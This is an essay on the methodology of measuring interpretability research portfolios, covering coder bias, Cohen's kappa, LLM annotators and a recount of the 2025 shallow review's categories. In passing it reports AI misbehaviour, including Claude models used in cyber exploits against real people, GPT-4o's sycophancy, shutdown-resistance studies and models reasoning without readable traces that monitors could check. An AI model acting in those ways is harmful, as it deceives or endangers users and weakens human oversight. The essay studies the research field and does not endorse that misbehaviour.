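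Potts's essay shows how hard it is to apply one boundary consistently. His list of interpretability's contributions to AI includes improvements that came from informal, ad hoc analysis of how models use attention. Free-form analysis also found the causes when GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, but Potts does not consider this a success for interpretability because, as far as the public knows, nobody identified a circuit or any other internal cause. He isn't contradicting himself, since he is asking about "cutting-edge interpretability" in that later passage, but a coder who took examples from both passages would end up with two different definitions.

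### Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic provides the clearest recent test of whether the work changes when its description does. As part of the shift in priorities that Lindsey announced in December 2026, the interpretability team has invested heavily in finding the causes of misbehaviour by Claude, including cyber exploits against real people and systems. The team could not have investigated these incidents before they happened, so at least this part of the work is new.

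Lindsey also gives a reason to develop monitors that read a model's activations: Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a human or an automated monitor to read. But the team's current research directions also include basic science on how models think and generalise, so classifying the whole team as pragmatic would overstate the change.

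A coder who relied on the team's stated priorities would also date the pragmatic turn too late for some of the work. Lindsey describes the shift as taking place "over the past year", which means since about December 2025, but he and his colleagues had already steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 by then, and that work is one of the best-known examples of the turn.

Shorter descriptions are even less reliable. Anthropic's *Research* page says in one line that its interpretability team studies how language models work internally "as a foundation for AI safety". The team's own page says that it "increasingly" applies its methods to real models, and that new techniques make unsafe behaviour easier to detect. A reader could classify the team's work as "ambitious" from the one-line summary and "pragmatic" from the longer description. Both are undated, so the difference between them isn't evidence of a trend.

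SAE research is a more ambiguous case. Cunningham and colleagues presented SAEs in 2023 as a step towards understanding networks, whereas Der and colleagues presented them in 2026 as a safety tool whose features can serve as probes for monitoring other transcripts. The uses of SAEs have changed as well as how researchers introduce them, but Der and colleagues still judged their SAE by how well its features described the text. Classifying the two papers by stated aim would therefore exaggerate how much the work changed, while classifying them by technique would miss the new use.

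### Making different years comparable

The simplest remedy is to use the same codebook every year. This works only if its rules describe the research rather than the vocabulary. "Reports a result on a task unrelated to interpretability" can mean the same thing in 2023 and 2026, whereas "describes itself as pragmatic" would match very little work from before December 2025. But a fixed codebook becomes outdated. If research on models that interpret themselves grows quickly, old rules may classify it as "neither", and the count will not show one of the more interesting changes in the field.

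The alternative is to update the codebook and recode the old work by the new rules. Knowledge of later events, such as the use of SAEs in safety audits, may then influence coders, so they should work from documents written at the time. But authors in 2023 had less reason to name a proxy task or explain how their work would help with AGI, because fewer people expected them to. If coders assume that work had no pragmatic aim because none was stated, they will undercount pragmatic research in the early years and overestimate its growth afterwards.

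If recoding everything is impractical, coders can classify one year's work under both sets of rules. The US National Center for Health Statistics did this with deaths from 1996 when a new international classification of causes of death came into use in 1999. Under the new rules, it attributed about 30% fewer of those deaths to influenza and pneumonia and about 55% more to Alzheimer's disease. Without this comparison, people could have mistaken the change for a medical trend.

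Suppose the old rules classify 24% of the overlap year's interpretability projects as pragmatic and the new rules classify 36%. Multiplying earlier pragmatic shares by 1.5 puts them roughly on the new scale. This assumes that other years had a similar mix of projects, which is doubtful in a field that changes this fast. If most of the difference came from studies that only edit prompts, the adjustment would overstate the pragmatic share in years with few such studies. Coders should therefore publish each project's label under both sets of rules, so that readers can see which kinds of work were reclassified.

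The field is probably small enough to recode in full, and the overlap year can then serve as a check. The year 2025 would be a good choice, because most of its papers appeared before the December posts made the two labels common, when researchers had less reason to describe their work in those terms.

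## How the coder's own view enters, and how agreement is measured

Most people qualified to do this recoding also have an opinion about which kind of interpretability work the field needs. That opinion can affect the count even if they follow the codebook honestly. It can enter through the definition a coder starts from, a forecast of where the research will lead, the authors' reputation, or how much a result must achieve before the coder considers it useful.

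### One abstract, two coders

Here is an invented abstract:

> We study how an open language model refuses harmful requests. Nine attention heads account for 60% of refusals on our test prompts. Strengthening their output raises the refusal rate on disguised harmful requests from 71% to 78%. A simple probe that blocks suspicious requests reaches 76%.

Coder A finds the DeepMind team's case for pragmatic work convincing, while coder B sides with Gao. Each has to choose one label.

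If both coders begin with the definition they know best, B looks for the goal of fully understanding a network, doesn't find it in a paper about one behaviour, and chooses "pragmatic". A looks for a goal concerning future systems and a proxy task for it. The abstract begins with a mechanism and mentions no such goal, so A chooses "ambitious". Each coder defines their own side's work strictly and gives everything else the other label. Other coders might define their own side's work loosely and include the paper in it, so knowing a coder's camp isn't enough to predict how their choices will skew the count.

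The two coders swap labels if the codebook asks for a forecast, such as whether the result is a step towards full understanding. B expects circuits like this one to add up to an account of the whole network, and so labels the paper ambitious. A suspects that the other 40% of refusals depend on messy heuristics that nobody will untangle, thinks the paper's main value is the test on disguised requests, and so labels it pragmatic. Rereading the abstract won't settle this, because they disagree about research that nobody has done yet.

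The two coders might also see a byline from Google DeepMind. B knows the team mainly from its announcement, so B assumes that the higher refusal rate was the purpose and the circuit only a means. A has followed the lead author's work for years, remembers several papers on circuits, and assumes the reverse. Both are using real information about the authors, so neither is classifying the abstract alone.

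They may also disagree about whether the result is useful. B sees a gain of seven percentage points on a safety problem. A is unimpressed because a much simpler probe scored 76% against the method's 78%, a difference of four prompts if the test had 200. A codebook could require a method to beat the best simple alternative, but someone would still have to decide whether the authors had tried hard enough to find one. Kantamneni and colleagues' experience with SAE probes suggests that the thoroughness of this search matters a lot.

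### Cohen's kappa

Suppose A and B then code 100 projects as pragmatic or not. A calls 30 of them pragmatic and B calls 55, including 25 of A's 30.

| | B: pragmatic | B: not pragmatic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: pragmatic | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| A: not pragmatic | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 25 + 40 = 65 projects, so their raw agreement is 65%. This sounds respectable, but two people who assigned labels at random would also agree fairly often. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for this in 1960, now known as Cohen's kappa:

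kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To find chance agreement, imagine that A and B keep their totals but hand out the labels without reading anything. Both would say "pragmatic" for 0.30 × 0.55 = 16.5% of projects, and both would say "not pragmatic" for 0.70 × 0.45 = 31.5%. Chance agreement is therefore 48%, and

kappa = (0.65 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) = 0.17 / 0.52 ≈ 0.33

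A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A and B's agreement is about a third of the way from chance to perfect. Reidsma and Carletta report in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* that computational linguists widely treat 0.8 as a guarantee that hand-coded data are good enough, tolerate 0.67 to 0.8, and distrust anything lower.

Much of the disagreement here arises because A labeled 30 projects pragmatic and B labeled 55. Even if B's 55 had included all 30 of A's, kappa could not have exceeded 0.52.

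But kappa doesn't measure how far two counts differ. Another pair of coders could also agree on 65 projects, 25 pragmatic and 40 not, but split their 35 disagreements almost evenly, so that one calls 42 projects pragmatic and the other 43. Their kappa would be only 0.28, lower than A and B's, yet the two would report nearly the same share of pragmatic projects. A and B would report 30% and 55%, because 30 of their 35 disagreements go in the same direction.

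Reidsma and Carletta argue that machine learning systems trained on hand-coded data can tolerate quite unreliable labels if the disagreements look like random noise. If the disagreements have a pattern, a system learns that pattern too, and its measured performance overstates its real performance. For a portfolio count, a consistent difference between camps is also more worrying than a similar amount of carelessness, so a study should publish the whole table of agreements and disagreements as well as kappa.

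### When like-minded coders agree

Artstein and Poesio write in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL* that agreement studies assume data are reliable if the coders can be shown to agree on the categories. Reliable data can still be wrong, because coders may agree by making the same mistake.

Suppose that A codes the 100 projects again with a colleague who shares A's views. Each calls 30 projects pragmatic, and they agree on 28 of those. Their raw agreement is 96% and their kappa is 0.90. B, who is from the other camp, does the same with a colleague who shares B's views. Each calls 55 projects pragmatic, they agree on 53 of those, and their kappa is 0.92. Either pair could publish a study with excellent agreement, but A's would report that 30% of the field is pragmatic and B's would report 55%.

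At least one of these figures must be wrong if the question has a single right answer. High agreement within a pair doesn't show which, because the colleagues may have started with the same definition, optimism about circuits and opinion of each lab. Discussing difficult cases before the final coding can increase their agreement further, because each learns how the other will code them.

### What happened with party manifestos

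Political scientists have tested coders more thoroughly than interpretability researchers have. The Comparative Manifesto Project estimates what political parties stand for by having people divide election manifestos into statements and assign each statement to one of 56 categories. Nearly every manifesto had only one coder. Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2011), in *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, asked trained coders to code sample manifestos that the project had already coded. They compared the coders with one another and with the project's published answers, estimated how often coders confused each category with others, and calculated how these mistakes affected the project's left–right scale. They concluded that misclassification was "a serious and systemic problem" and recommended a much simpler scheme.

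Two teams can also reach different answers under the same rules. *Manifestos and ideology* compares two codings of manifestos from two Brazilian parties. Both teams followed the project's protocol but placed the parties at different points on the left–right scale.

McDonald and Budge defend the project in *Getting it (approximately) right (and center and left!)*. They argue that its estimates have proved robust in a wide variety of research, and that of two earlier assessments of their random error, one greatly overstated the data's reliability and the other understated it. The estimates for individual manifestos could still be seriously wrong. Researchers who compare many parties over decades can often tolerate random errors because they partly cancel out. But if coders from one camp tended to choose one label more often, that bias would not cancel out, however many projects they coded.

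The case for a second coder also applies to interpretability, but we can't infer the likely size of the problem from the manifesto results. Two labels are much easier to remember than 56 categories, so coders should confuse them less often. But many manifesto categories are topics that a text usually mentions openly, such as the welfare state or the military, whereas a coder often has to infer a research paper's ultimate purpose. Mikhaylov and colleagues could also check against the project's published codings, while "ambitious" and "pragmatic" have no accepted set of right answers.

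A separate experiment tested the effect of knowing who wrote a text. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, gave each of ten coders 200 statements about immigration from Austrian manifestos. They randomly attributed each statement to one of four parties or left it without a party name. One statement read "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", with a party's name after "We" in other versions. Because the assignment was random, a consistent difference in how coders classified the versions had to come from the name.

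Naming the Greens multiplied the odds of a more favourable label by about 2.6, and naming the far-right Freedom Party roughly halved them. Naming either of the two mainstream parties made no difference. The coders seemed to rely on party names most when a statement was ambiguous.

A similar effect is plausible in interpretability, because abstracts are often ambiguous about their purpose and a few labs have well-known positions. If it follows the Austrian pattern, it would mostly affect papers from groups with a strong reputation, such as Nanda's or Gao's, and matter little for papers from an unfamiliar university. It might also be weaker, because people tend to feel more strongly about the Freedom Party than about a research lab, and an abstract contains more evidence than one sentence from a manifesto.

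Knowing the author can make a coder more accurate, because someone who has talked to a research team may know its purpose better than a reader of the abstract. But if the count is meant to test whether DeepMind's work has become pragmatic, a coder who labels a paper "pragmatic" because it came from DeepMind is assuming the answer.

### Language models as coders

A language model can apply the same instructions to thousands of papers, which makes it an attractive replacement for two experts who disagree. Researchers already use models for similar tasks. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) used one to sort papers that combined AI with supercomputers into those that build or improve AI and those that apply existing AI to other fields. This distinction is probably easier to draw than ambitious versus pragmatic, since it depends mainly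 on what the researchers did and less on why.

Models can be very consistent and still biased. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, repeated the Austrian experiment with two OpenAI models and two of Meta's Llama models. Each model labelled all 200 statements ten times with each party name and ten times without one. The researchers measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle more than two coders. Most scores between runs of the same model were close to 0.8 or higher, and Llama's were close to 1. Agreement between the models and the human coders was much lower, at 0.43 to 0.56.

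The table shows how much each party name multiplied the odds of a more favourable label, compared with the same statement without a name.

| Party name | Human coders | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | 2.6 | 10.7 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| People's Party (centre-right) | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Freedom Party | 0.5 | 0.05 |

These ratios somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because a coder who answers more consistently tends to have more extreme ratios even if the bias is no greater. The effects are still large when measured in percentage points. The Freedom Party's name made the models 17 points more likely to call a statement negative, and the Greens' name made them 14 points more likely to call it positive. Unlike the human coders, the models also reacted to the names of the mainstream parties. With the Social Democrats' name, GPT-4o changed 18% of its neutral labels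 to positive and none to negative. The human coders changed similar shares in each direction, which is closer to noise.

Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the bias, but it largely disappeared when Vallejo Vera and Driggers used 200 statements on less divisive subjects, where the parties' positions were less predictable. A model that codes interpretability papers might therefore be unbiased about most labs but biased about those whose positions are well known. Deleting the labs' names would be safer than asking the model to disregard them.

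In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested whether researchers would reach the same conclusions from a model's labels as from human labels. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They ran 2,361 comparisons between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones, once with human labels and once with each model's. A model failed a comparison if its labels changed whether the difference was statistically significant or reversed the direction of the difference.

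Labels from the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and labels from the smallest about 50%. For GPT-4o, the 31% is an average of two failure rates. When the human labels showed no difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one in 26% of cases. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in another 4%. Even when GPT-4o's labels correctly showed a difference, the estimated size was off by about 40% on average.

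Asking whether DeepMind's papers are more pragmatic than Anthropic's, or whether pragmatic work grew between 2025 and 2026, involves the same sort of comparison. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying ideology or how a text frames an issue. Deciding what a research paper is for seems more like classifying ideology than detecting humour.

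Accurate labels didn't guarantee correct conclusions. On one task, a model scored 96% on a standard measure of accuracy but still had a 16% risk of a wrong conclusion, because its few mistakes could be more common in one group than in the other. No style of prompt helped much, though small changes in wording could still alter individual results. A dishonest researcher could have produced a false difference in 94% of the comparisons where no real difference existed, by choosing among the 18 models and a handful of prompts for each task. Limiting the choice to the seven best models reduced this to 70%.

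The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, and today's are much more capable, so they probably make fewer mistakes on these tasks. But Baumann and colleagues made the tasks easier by removing texts on which the human annotators disagreed, and in interpretability, how such texts are classified determines the count.

Human labels are valuable even in small numbers. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate of false differences was about 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers combined human and model labels without a statistical correction. The corrections Baumann and colleagues tested also reduced false differences, but could make researchers miss many more real ones.

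A better model can't settle how the categories should be defined. A capable model should consistently label the abstract about refusals as not ambitious if the prompt defines ambitious research as seeking a complete account of a network, and as ambitious if the definition includes any attempt to explain a model's internal mechanisms. Using one model removes the disagreement between A and B, but whoever writes the prompt still decides which of them is right. Leaving out the definition wouldn't make the model neutral, because its labels would then depend on what it learned about the two words in training, which may well include the December 2025 posts and the arguments that followed.

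Keyword lists also reflect their makers' definitions. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used two lists to sort papers on AI safety and ethics. They took 102,329 conference papers, kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model filter out irrelevant ones. The remaining 6,442 papers counted as "pure" safety or ethics if all their matches came from one list, and as mixed otherwise. Only 9.5% of papers were mixed, but 51% of authors with at least two papers were, so the unit of counting again makes a large difference. Roytburg and Miller associate interpretability with safety and transparency with ethics, while acknowledging that both deal with the opacity of models. If their keywords follow that division, two abstracts describing the same experiment could end up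 in different fields.

### A test of the two labels

There seems to be no published study in which several people independently classified the same interpretability projects as ambitious or pragmatic. Such a study would be fairly easy to run.

In *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff sets conditions for a good test. Coders must work independently, using only the same written instructions. There must be enough of them to reflect the range of people who will rely on the results, and two may be too few. They should also be interchangeable, so that replacing one with another makes no difference. This test would show whether people from the two camps are interchangeable.

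The organisers could choose 100 projects from 2025 and recruit twelve coders: four who favour ambitious work, four who favour pragmatic work, and four who know the field but have not taken a side. At five minutes per project, each coder would need a little over eight hours. One person from each camp would write the codebook together, try it on other projects, and make no changes after that. Coders should record the stated aim and the main test separately before choosing an overall label, and the codebook should allow "both" and "neither". Coders would also copy out the sentence that most influenced their choice, so that readers could see whether a disagreement came from the text or from the coder's existing views.

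To hide the authors, the organisers would have to remove names, labs and acknowledgements, and probably model names too, because a paper about the internals of Claude is very likely to come from Anthropic. Some coders would still recognise papers, so coders could guess the lab after coding each one, and the organisers could report the recognised papers separately. In a second round with new projects, each coder could see the real byline on a random half, which would measure the effect of reputation much as the Austrian experiment did.

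The most informative comparison would be between pairs of coders from the same camp and pairs from opposite camps. If kappa were around 0.8 within each camp but 0.3 between them, the coders' views would be affecting the labels. If kappa were low for all pairs, the more likely cause would be a vague codebook or uninformative abstracts. High agreement across all pairs would support using the labels to count the field. Small differences in kappa wouldn't mean much, because a kappa of 0.33 from a single pair and 100 projects has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.51. The organisers should also compare the totals, since coders can disagree about many projects and still put the same share in each category.

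They could then give the same 100 projects to several language models, once with the joint codebook and once with each camp's preferred definition. Apart from the small variation between runs, any change in a model's count would come from the definition. The models should come from different developers, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all make models that could do the coding and have interpretability teams whose work would be in the sample.

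The organisers should publish every coder's label for every project rather than settle disagreements by majority vote, because a vote would make the result depend on how many coders they had recruited from each camp.

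## A real count, recoded: the 2025 shallow review and other surveys

Until someone runs such a test, the closest thing to a portfolio count of interpretability is part of a much larger survey, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). It sorts a year of technical safety work into about 70 research agendas and estimates how many FTEs most of them have. One agenda is named "pragmatic interpretability", so a reader could easily take a figure for the field's balance from the review, though it was not designed to compare ambitious with pragmatic work.

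### How the team made the review

The review covers 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. The team collected papers from the preprint server arXiv with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, and posts from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Software gathered more than 3,000 links, and a language model then discarded the irrelevant ones and gave the rest provisional categories. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, this step systematically omitted some links, so people reviewed and reclassified a more cautiously filtered list by hand. About 700 of the scraped links remained, and the finished review has about 800.

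People also drew up the categories, adapting the previous year's list by splitting and merging many agendas. They tried having a language model update the scheme from the papers, but the results weren't very good. Ten friends in AI safety reviewed the draft, and the team asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best. The team still calls its review shallow because its members specialize in almost none of the areas and spent only about two hours on each entry.

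At least one error survived all this checking. Someone from AE Studio, a company with its own entry, commented that the titles of the three papers in that entry did not exist, although the links led to real work. A critique in the same entry had an invented title and a placeholder for a link. The commenter blamed a language model, and the entry now has the correct titles. The entry has nothing to do with interpretability, but anyone who had recoded it from titles alone would have relied on invented ones.

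The search terms probably matter more. They don't include "interpretability", so the review could easily miss a university paper on circuits that never mentions safety and is by someone outside the chosen 120. The review therefore probably undercounts the curiosity-driven science that Bau defends.

Arb Research warns that people and work can appear in several categories, and that the interpretability section "isn't very conceptually clean". An agenda may be a group of projects with similar methods or similar aims, or a set of people who work together. "Sparse coding" is a method and "pragmatic interpretability" is mostly an aim, so a project can easily fit both categories.

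The team also changed its broadest division, from "control" versus "understanding" in 2024 to "black-box" versus "white-box" in 2025, using "white-box" as another name for interpretability. Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the model's internals for control, so it fits "control" in the old scheme and "white-box" in the new one. DeepMind's shutdown study explained a model's behaviour without looking inside it, which suggests "understanding" and "black-box". The 2025 review lists that study among DeepMind's outputs but not in any interpretability category, and puts Palisade's study of the same behaviour under red-teaming.

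The annual reviews can't show how fast the field is growing either. They have about 200 links for 2023, 300 for 2024 and 800 for 2025. The team puts the field's growth at around 20% a year, which would have turned 300 links into 360. The team says it also searched harder, which presumably explains most of the remaining increase.

### The fourteen interpretability categories

The FTE ranges below are the team's estimates, and the midpoints and totals are calculated from them. Outputs are papers and posts, and the total includes some of them more than once.

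| Category | What researchers do | FTEs | Midpoint | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Work out a model's internal algorithms | 100–200 | 150 | 33 |
| Sparse coding | Break activations into features, mostly with SAEs | 50–100 | 75 | 44 |
| Monitoring concepts | Find directions for concepts such as deception and watch them | 50–100 | 75 | 11 |
| Activation engineering | Change activations to steer behaviour | 20–100 | 60 | 15 |
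| Pragmatic interpretability | Tackle safety problems, with proxy tasks for feedback | 30–60 | 45 | 3 |
| Other interpretability | Whatever fits nowhere else | 30–60 | 45 | 19 |
| Data attribution | Trace behaviour to training examples | 30–60 | 45 | 12 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | Decode what a model knows but doesn't say | 20–40 | 30 | 9 |
| Lie and deception detectors | Detect when a model is lying | 10–50 | 30 | 11 |
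| Learning dynamics | Study how structures form during training | 10–50 | 30 | 14 |
| Representation geometry | Study the shapes that activations form | 10–50 | 30 | 13 |
| Model diffing | Find what fine-tuning changed | 10–30 | 20 | 9 |
| Causal abstractions | Check whether a network follows a given algorithm | 10–30 | 20 | 3 |
| Human inductive biases | Compare how AI systems and people learn | 4 | 4 | 6 |
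| **Total** | | **384–934** | **659** | **202** |

Monitoring concepts and activation engineering come last in the review, under their own subheading, and are easy to overlook. Without them, the midpoints add up to only 524.

### From 7% to 51%

The simplest estimate of the pragmatic share is 45 out of 659, or 7%. It leaves out several other categories that contain work DeepMind's definition would cover, so the table below adds them in stages.

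| What counts as pragmatic | Midpoint FTEs | Share of FTEs | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the category with that name | 45 | 7% | 1% |
| Also detectors, latent knowledge and model diffing | 125 | 19% | 16% |
| Also monitoring concepts and activation engineering | 260 | 39% | 29% |
| Also sparse coding | 335 | 51% | 50% |

These figures assume that each category belongs entirely to one class, that nobody's time counts in two categories, and that the midpoints are right. Under the same assumptions, overlooking the last two categories would give 9% for the first row, 24% for the second, and 38% after adding sparse coding.

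The second row relies on what the reviewers say each agenda is for. They suggest that detectors could flag suspicious behaviour during tests or after deployment, reading latent knowledge could help people supervise a model that is trying to deceive them, and model diffing could show whether fine-tuning had introduced dangerous capabilities. Model diffing is the least certain fit of the three, because people may also study fine-tuning just to understand it.

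The third row has the best support. The reviewers mention suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested as one use of monitoring concepts, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. Activation engineering includes Casademunt and Juang's project on misleading cues, one of the DeepMind team's examples of pragmatic work. A coder who counts only the named category leaves that project out.

Sparse coding is much harder to place. The reviewers say it aims to break activations into basic components, which is an ambitious goal, and then to identify deception and other misbehaviour, which is a pragmatic one. The papers are just as mixed, and include Kantamneni and colleagues' study of 113 probing tasks and Anthropic's work on circuit tracing. Splitting the category evenly would make the pragmatic share 45%.

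A coder who counts work as pragmatic if it has any expected safety benefit must also count reverse engineering, because the reviewers expect it to help with alignment audits. Adding it would bring the pragmatic share to 74%.

The ambitious share depends just as much on the definition. The reviewers cross-reference only one category, reverse engineering, to "ambitious mech interp", and it has 23% of the FTEs. If only that category counts as ambitious and only the named category counts as pragmatic, 70% of the FTEs are neither. If everything outside the named category counts as ambitious, the ambitious share is 93%.

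The FTE ranges are wide, but they affect the result less than the definition does. If each true figure is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, independently of the others, the narrowest share would usually be within about 3 percentage points of 7%, and the broadest within about 7 points of 51%. Replacing midpoints with geometric means, which give less weight to the high end of a range such as 20–100, produces shares of 7% and 50%. If all the errors pushed a share in the same direction, the narrowest could be anywhere from 3% to 14% and the broadest from 30% to 71%.

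These figures all use the reviewers' boundary around interpretability. DeepMind's wider scope would add some work from the black-box half. Two candidates are chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or models check an AI's written reasoning (10–100 FTEs), and emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave broadly (10–50 FTEs). The reviewers cross-reference emergent misalignment to pragmatic interpretability. Counting both as pragmatic would raise the narrowest share from 7% to 17% without reclassifying any white-box work.

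### Where the categories overlap

The entries for "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" have the same ten names, the same range of 30–60 FTEs and the same cross-references. The rationale for "other" ends with the suggestion 'Or be "pragmatic"'. Of the ten people, only Been Kim, Neel Nanda and Sam Marks wrote any of the three outputs listed under "pragmatic", while all but Kim wrote something listed under "other".

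It isn't clear from the two entries why they match, and it would be wrong to assume a copying error without checking the project's public data. If the reviewers did enter a single estimate twice, the total would fall from 659 to 614. If the 45 FTEs were then divided between the two categories in proportion to their outputs, pragmatic interpretability would have about six, or 1% of the total.

Some people also appear in several categories. Lee Sharkey is listed under reverse engineering, pragmatic interpretability and other interpretability, and three of the papers in the reverse-engineering list are his. Nanda appears in five of the fourteen categories. Leo Gao appears under reverse engineering, sparse coding and, in the black-box half, chain-of-thought monitoring. If the reviewers estimated each category separately, they may have counted some of these people's time more than once. We can't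 tell how much from the names alone, because the reviewers don't say how anyone divides their time.

The review also puts related papers in different categories and lists some papers more than once. The study behind the auditing game is in the pragmatic category. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which seems from its title to be about automating such audits, is under reverse engineering. It also appears under red-teaming, where the reviewers credit it to a different lead author. At least nine papers appear in more than one white-box category, and a post about uses for deception probes appears in three.

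The pragmatic category's first output is the DeepMind team's announcement, which came out on 1 December 2025, the day after the review's period ended. The reviewers allow a few exceptions to the cutoff, and their description of the category follows the announcement closely, including the proxy tasks and the path to AGI. But the announcement mostly discusses projects that researchers had already carried out, and the reviewers put some of those in other categories. The category is therefore a poor measure of how much pragmatic work people did in 2025, and is closer to a record of who had become associated with the name.

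The reviewers also guessed each agenda's broad approach, using "engineering" for iterating over a model's outputs and "cognitive" for understanding its algorithms. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety labels pragmatic interpretability "cognitive" and gives reverse engineering essentially the same label. It labels sparse coding and activation engineering "engineering / cognitive". Anyone who used this scale to separate practical work from attempts at understanding would put pragmatic interpretability in the same group as reverse engineering.

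### A language model's survey of 617 papers

*Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed papers from the machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The researchers searched abstracts for "explainable", "interpretable" and the matching nouns, then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to discard papers that were not mainly about explaining models. They had the same model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each of the remaining 617 papers claims, but did not ask it to judge whether the claims were true.

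They report that 31% of the papers are about concept-based explanations, including SAEs, and 19% are about mechanistic interpretability. These groups can overlap, so between 31% and 50% of the papers are in at least one of them. They also report that 76% "demonstrate or discuss" a concrete downstream impact, which readers might mistake for the pragmatic share.

The model was actually asked whether a paper claims to demonstrate a concrete downstream impact through experiments, so discussing one should not have been enough. The examples in the question are debugging a model, improving its performance and finding spurious correlations. A paper that makes an image classifier slightly more accurate would qualify, though it has no connection with AGI. The model also wasn't asked to separate pragmatic from applied work, or to judge whether a simpler method would have done as well.

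The sample also differs greatly from the field that the shallow review describes. On average, half the papers are presented as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, 46% demonstrate applications in computer vision, and about one in six examines models other than neural networks. Nearly all the work in the review's white-box section concerns already trained neural networks, and much of it concerns language models.

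The figure for mechanistic interpretability depends on how authors describe their work, because the question is whether the paper "claims" to be primarily about it. Saphra and Wiegreffe pointed out that researchers have good reasons to adopt the word "mechanistic". The share of papers making this claim rose at all three conferences from one year to the next.

| Conference | Earlier year | Later year |
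|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS (2023, 2024) | 18% | 23% |
| ICML (2023, 2024) | 8% | 17% |
| ICLR (2024, 2025) | 20% | 30% |

The reported 19% is a plain average of these six figures, which gives the smallest set of papers as much weight as the largest. The fractions in the appendix imply about 38 papers for ICML 2023 and 163 for ICLR 2025. Weighting each conference by its number of papers raises the share to about 22%. The share also varies by conference. Moshkovitz and colleagues repeated the exercise on two 2025 conferences and found that 27% of the relevant papers were mechanistic at ACL, which covers language, and 8% at CVPR, which covers vision.

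To test the model's accuracy, the researchers picked 25 paper-question pairs at random and answered each question by hand. They agreed with the model on 22 of the 25 (88%). With so few checks, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 70% to 96%. There were 20 questions, so each was checked little more than once on average, and the one about mechanistic interpretability may not have been checked at all.

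Agreement of 88% is also less impressive than it sounds, because many of the questions nearly always have the same answer. For example, fewer than 1% of the papers demonstrate an application in speech recognition. Someone who gave the more common answer to every question without reading any papers would match the model about 78% of the time, which is well inside the confidence interval.

The same researchers surveyed 34 people who had used explainability methods. Four (12%) had used mechanistic interpretability in the project they described, while 71% had used feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input affected the output. The sample is small and self-selected, but it suggests that a count of users would look very different from a count of papers.

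### Two wider counts of safety research

Two other studies from 2026 cover AI safety as a whole, with interpretability only as a part of it. To study how safety research treats racial harm, Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The model assigned each paper, based on its title and abstract, to exactly one of four classes: AI ethics, AI safety, reliability and explainable AI, or general machine learning. It put 2,182 papers, or 3% of the total, in the safety class, which grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

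Silva and Oduro's definitions split interpretability between safety, which includes "interpreting" highly capable systems, and reliability, which includes explaining narrow or deployed models. A study of Claude's circuits should therefore count as safety and a study of an image classifier as reliability. Work on GPT-2 Small, or on the tiny networks that Gao considers a natural place to start, could go either way, because those models are neither highly capable nor in commercial use. If the language model classified this work as reliability, the safety class would lose a good deal of ambitious research and keep most pragmatic research. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that much depends on the definitions, which they call their main design decision.

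They also found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics. This figure can't be used as a pragmatic share either, because both ambitious and pragmatic research use such metrics. An SAE's reconstruction error and a probe's score on a set of jailbreaks are both automated metrics.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, 1,775 on AI ethics and 1,780 on AI safety, and developed a list of risks and ways to reduce them. For the main classification, one of the two authors gave each paper up to three categories. To limit bias, this coder saw only titles and abstracts, in random order, with the categories reordered each time. These precautions would also suit a count of ambitious and pragmatic work. But with a single coder, nobody can tell how far another person would have agreed.

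The near-equal numbers of ethics and safety papers are a poor measure of the relative size of the two fields. The ethics papers are the complete output of two conferences. The safety papers come from an earlier collection, enlarged with work from 35 labs and individual researchers, because safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Choosing 70 labs and researchers instead of 35 would have made safety look larger.

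### Why the counts don't convert

The four counts differ in almost every choice that a codebook has to make.

| Count | What it covers | Labels for each item | Who chose the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arb Research | About 800 links and estimated FTEs in technical safety | One or more agendas | People, after a language model's first sort |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 explainability papers from three conferences | 20 yes-or-no answers | A language model |
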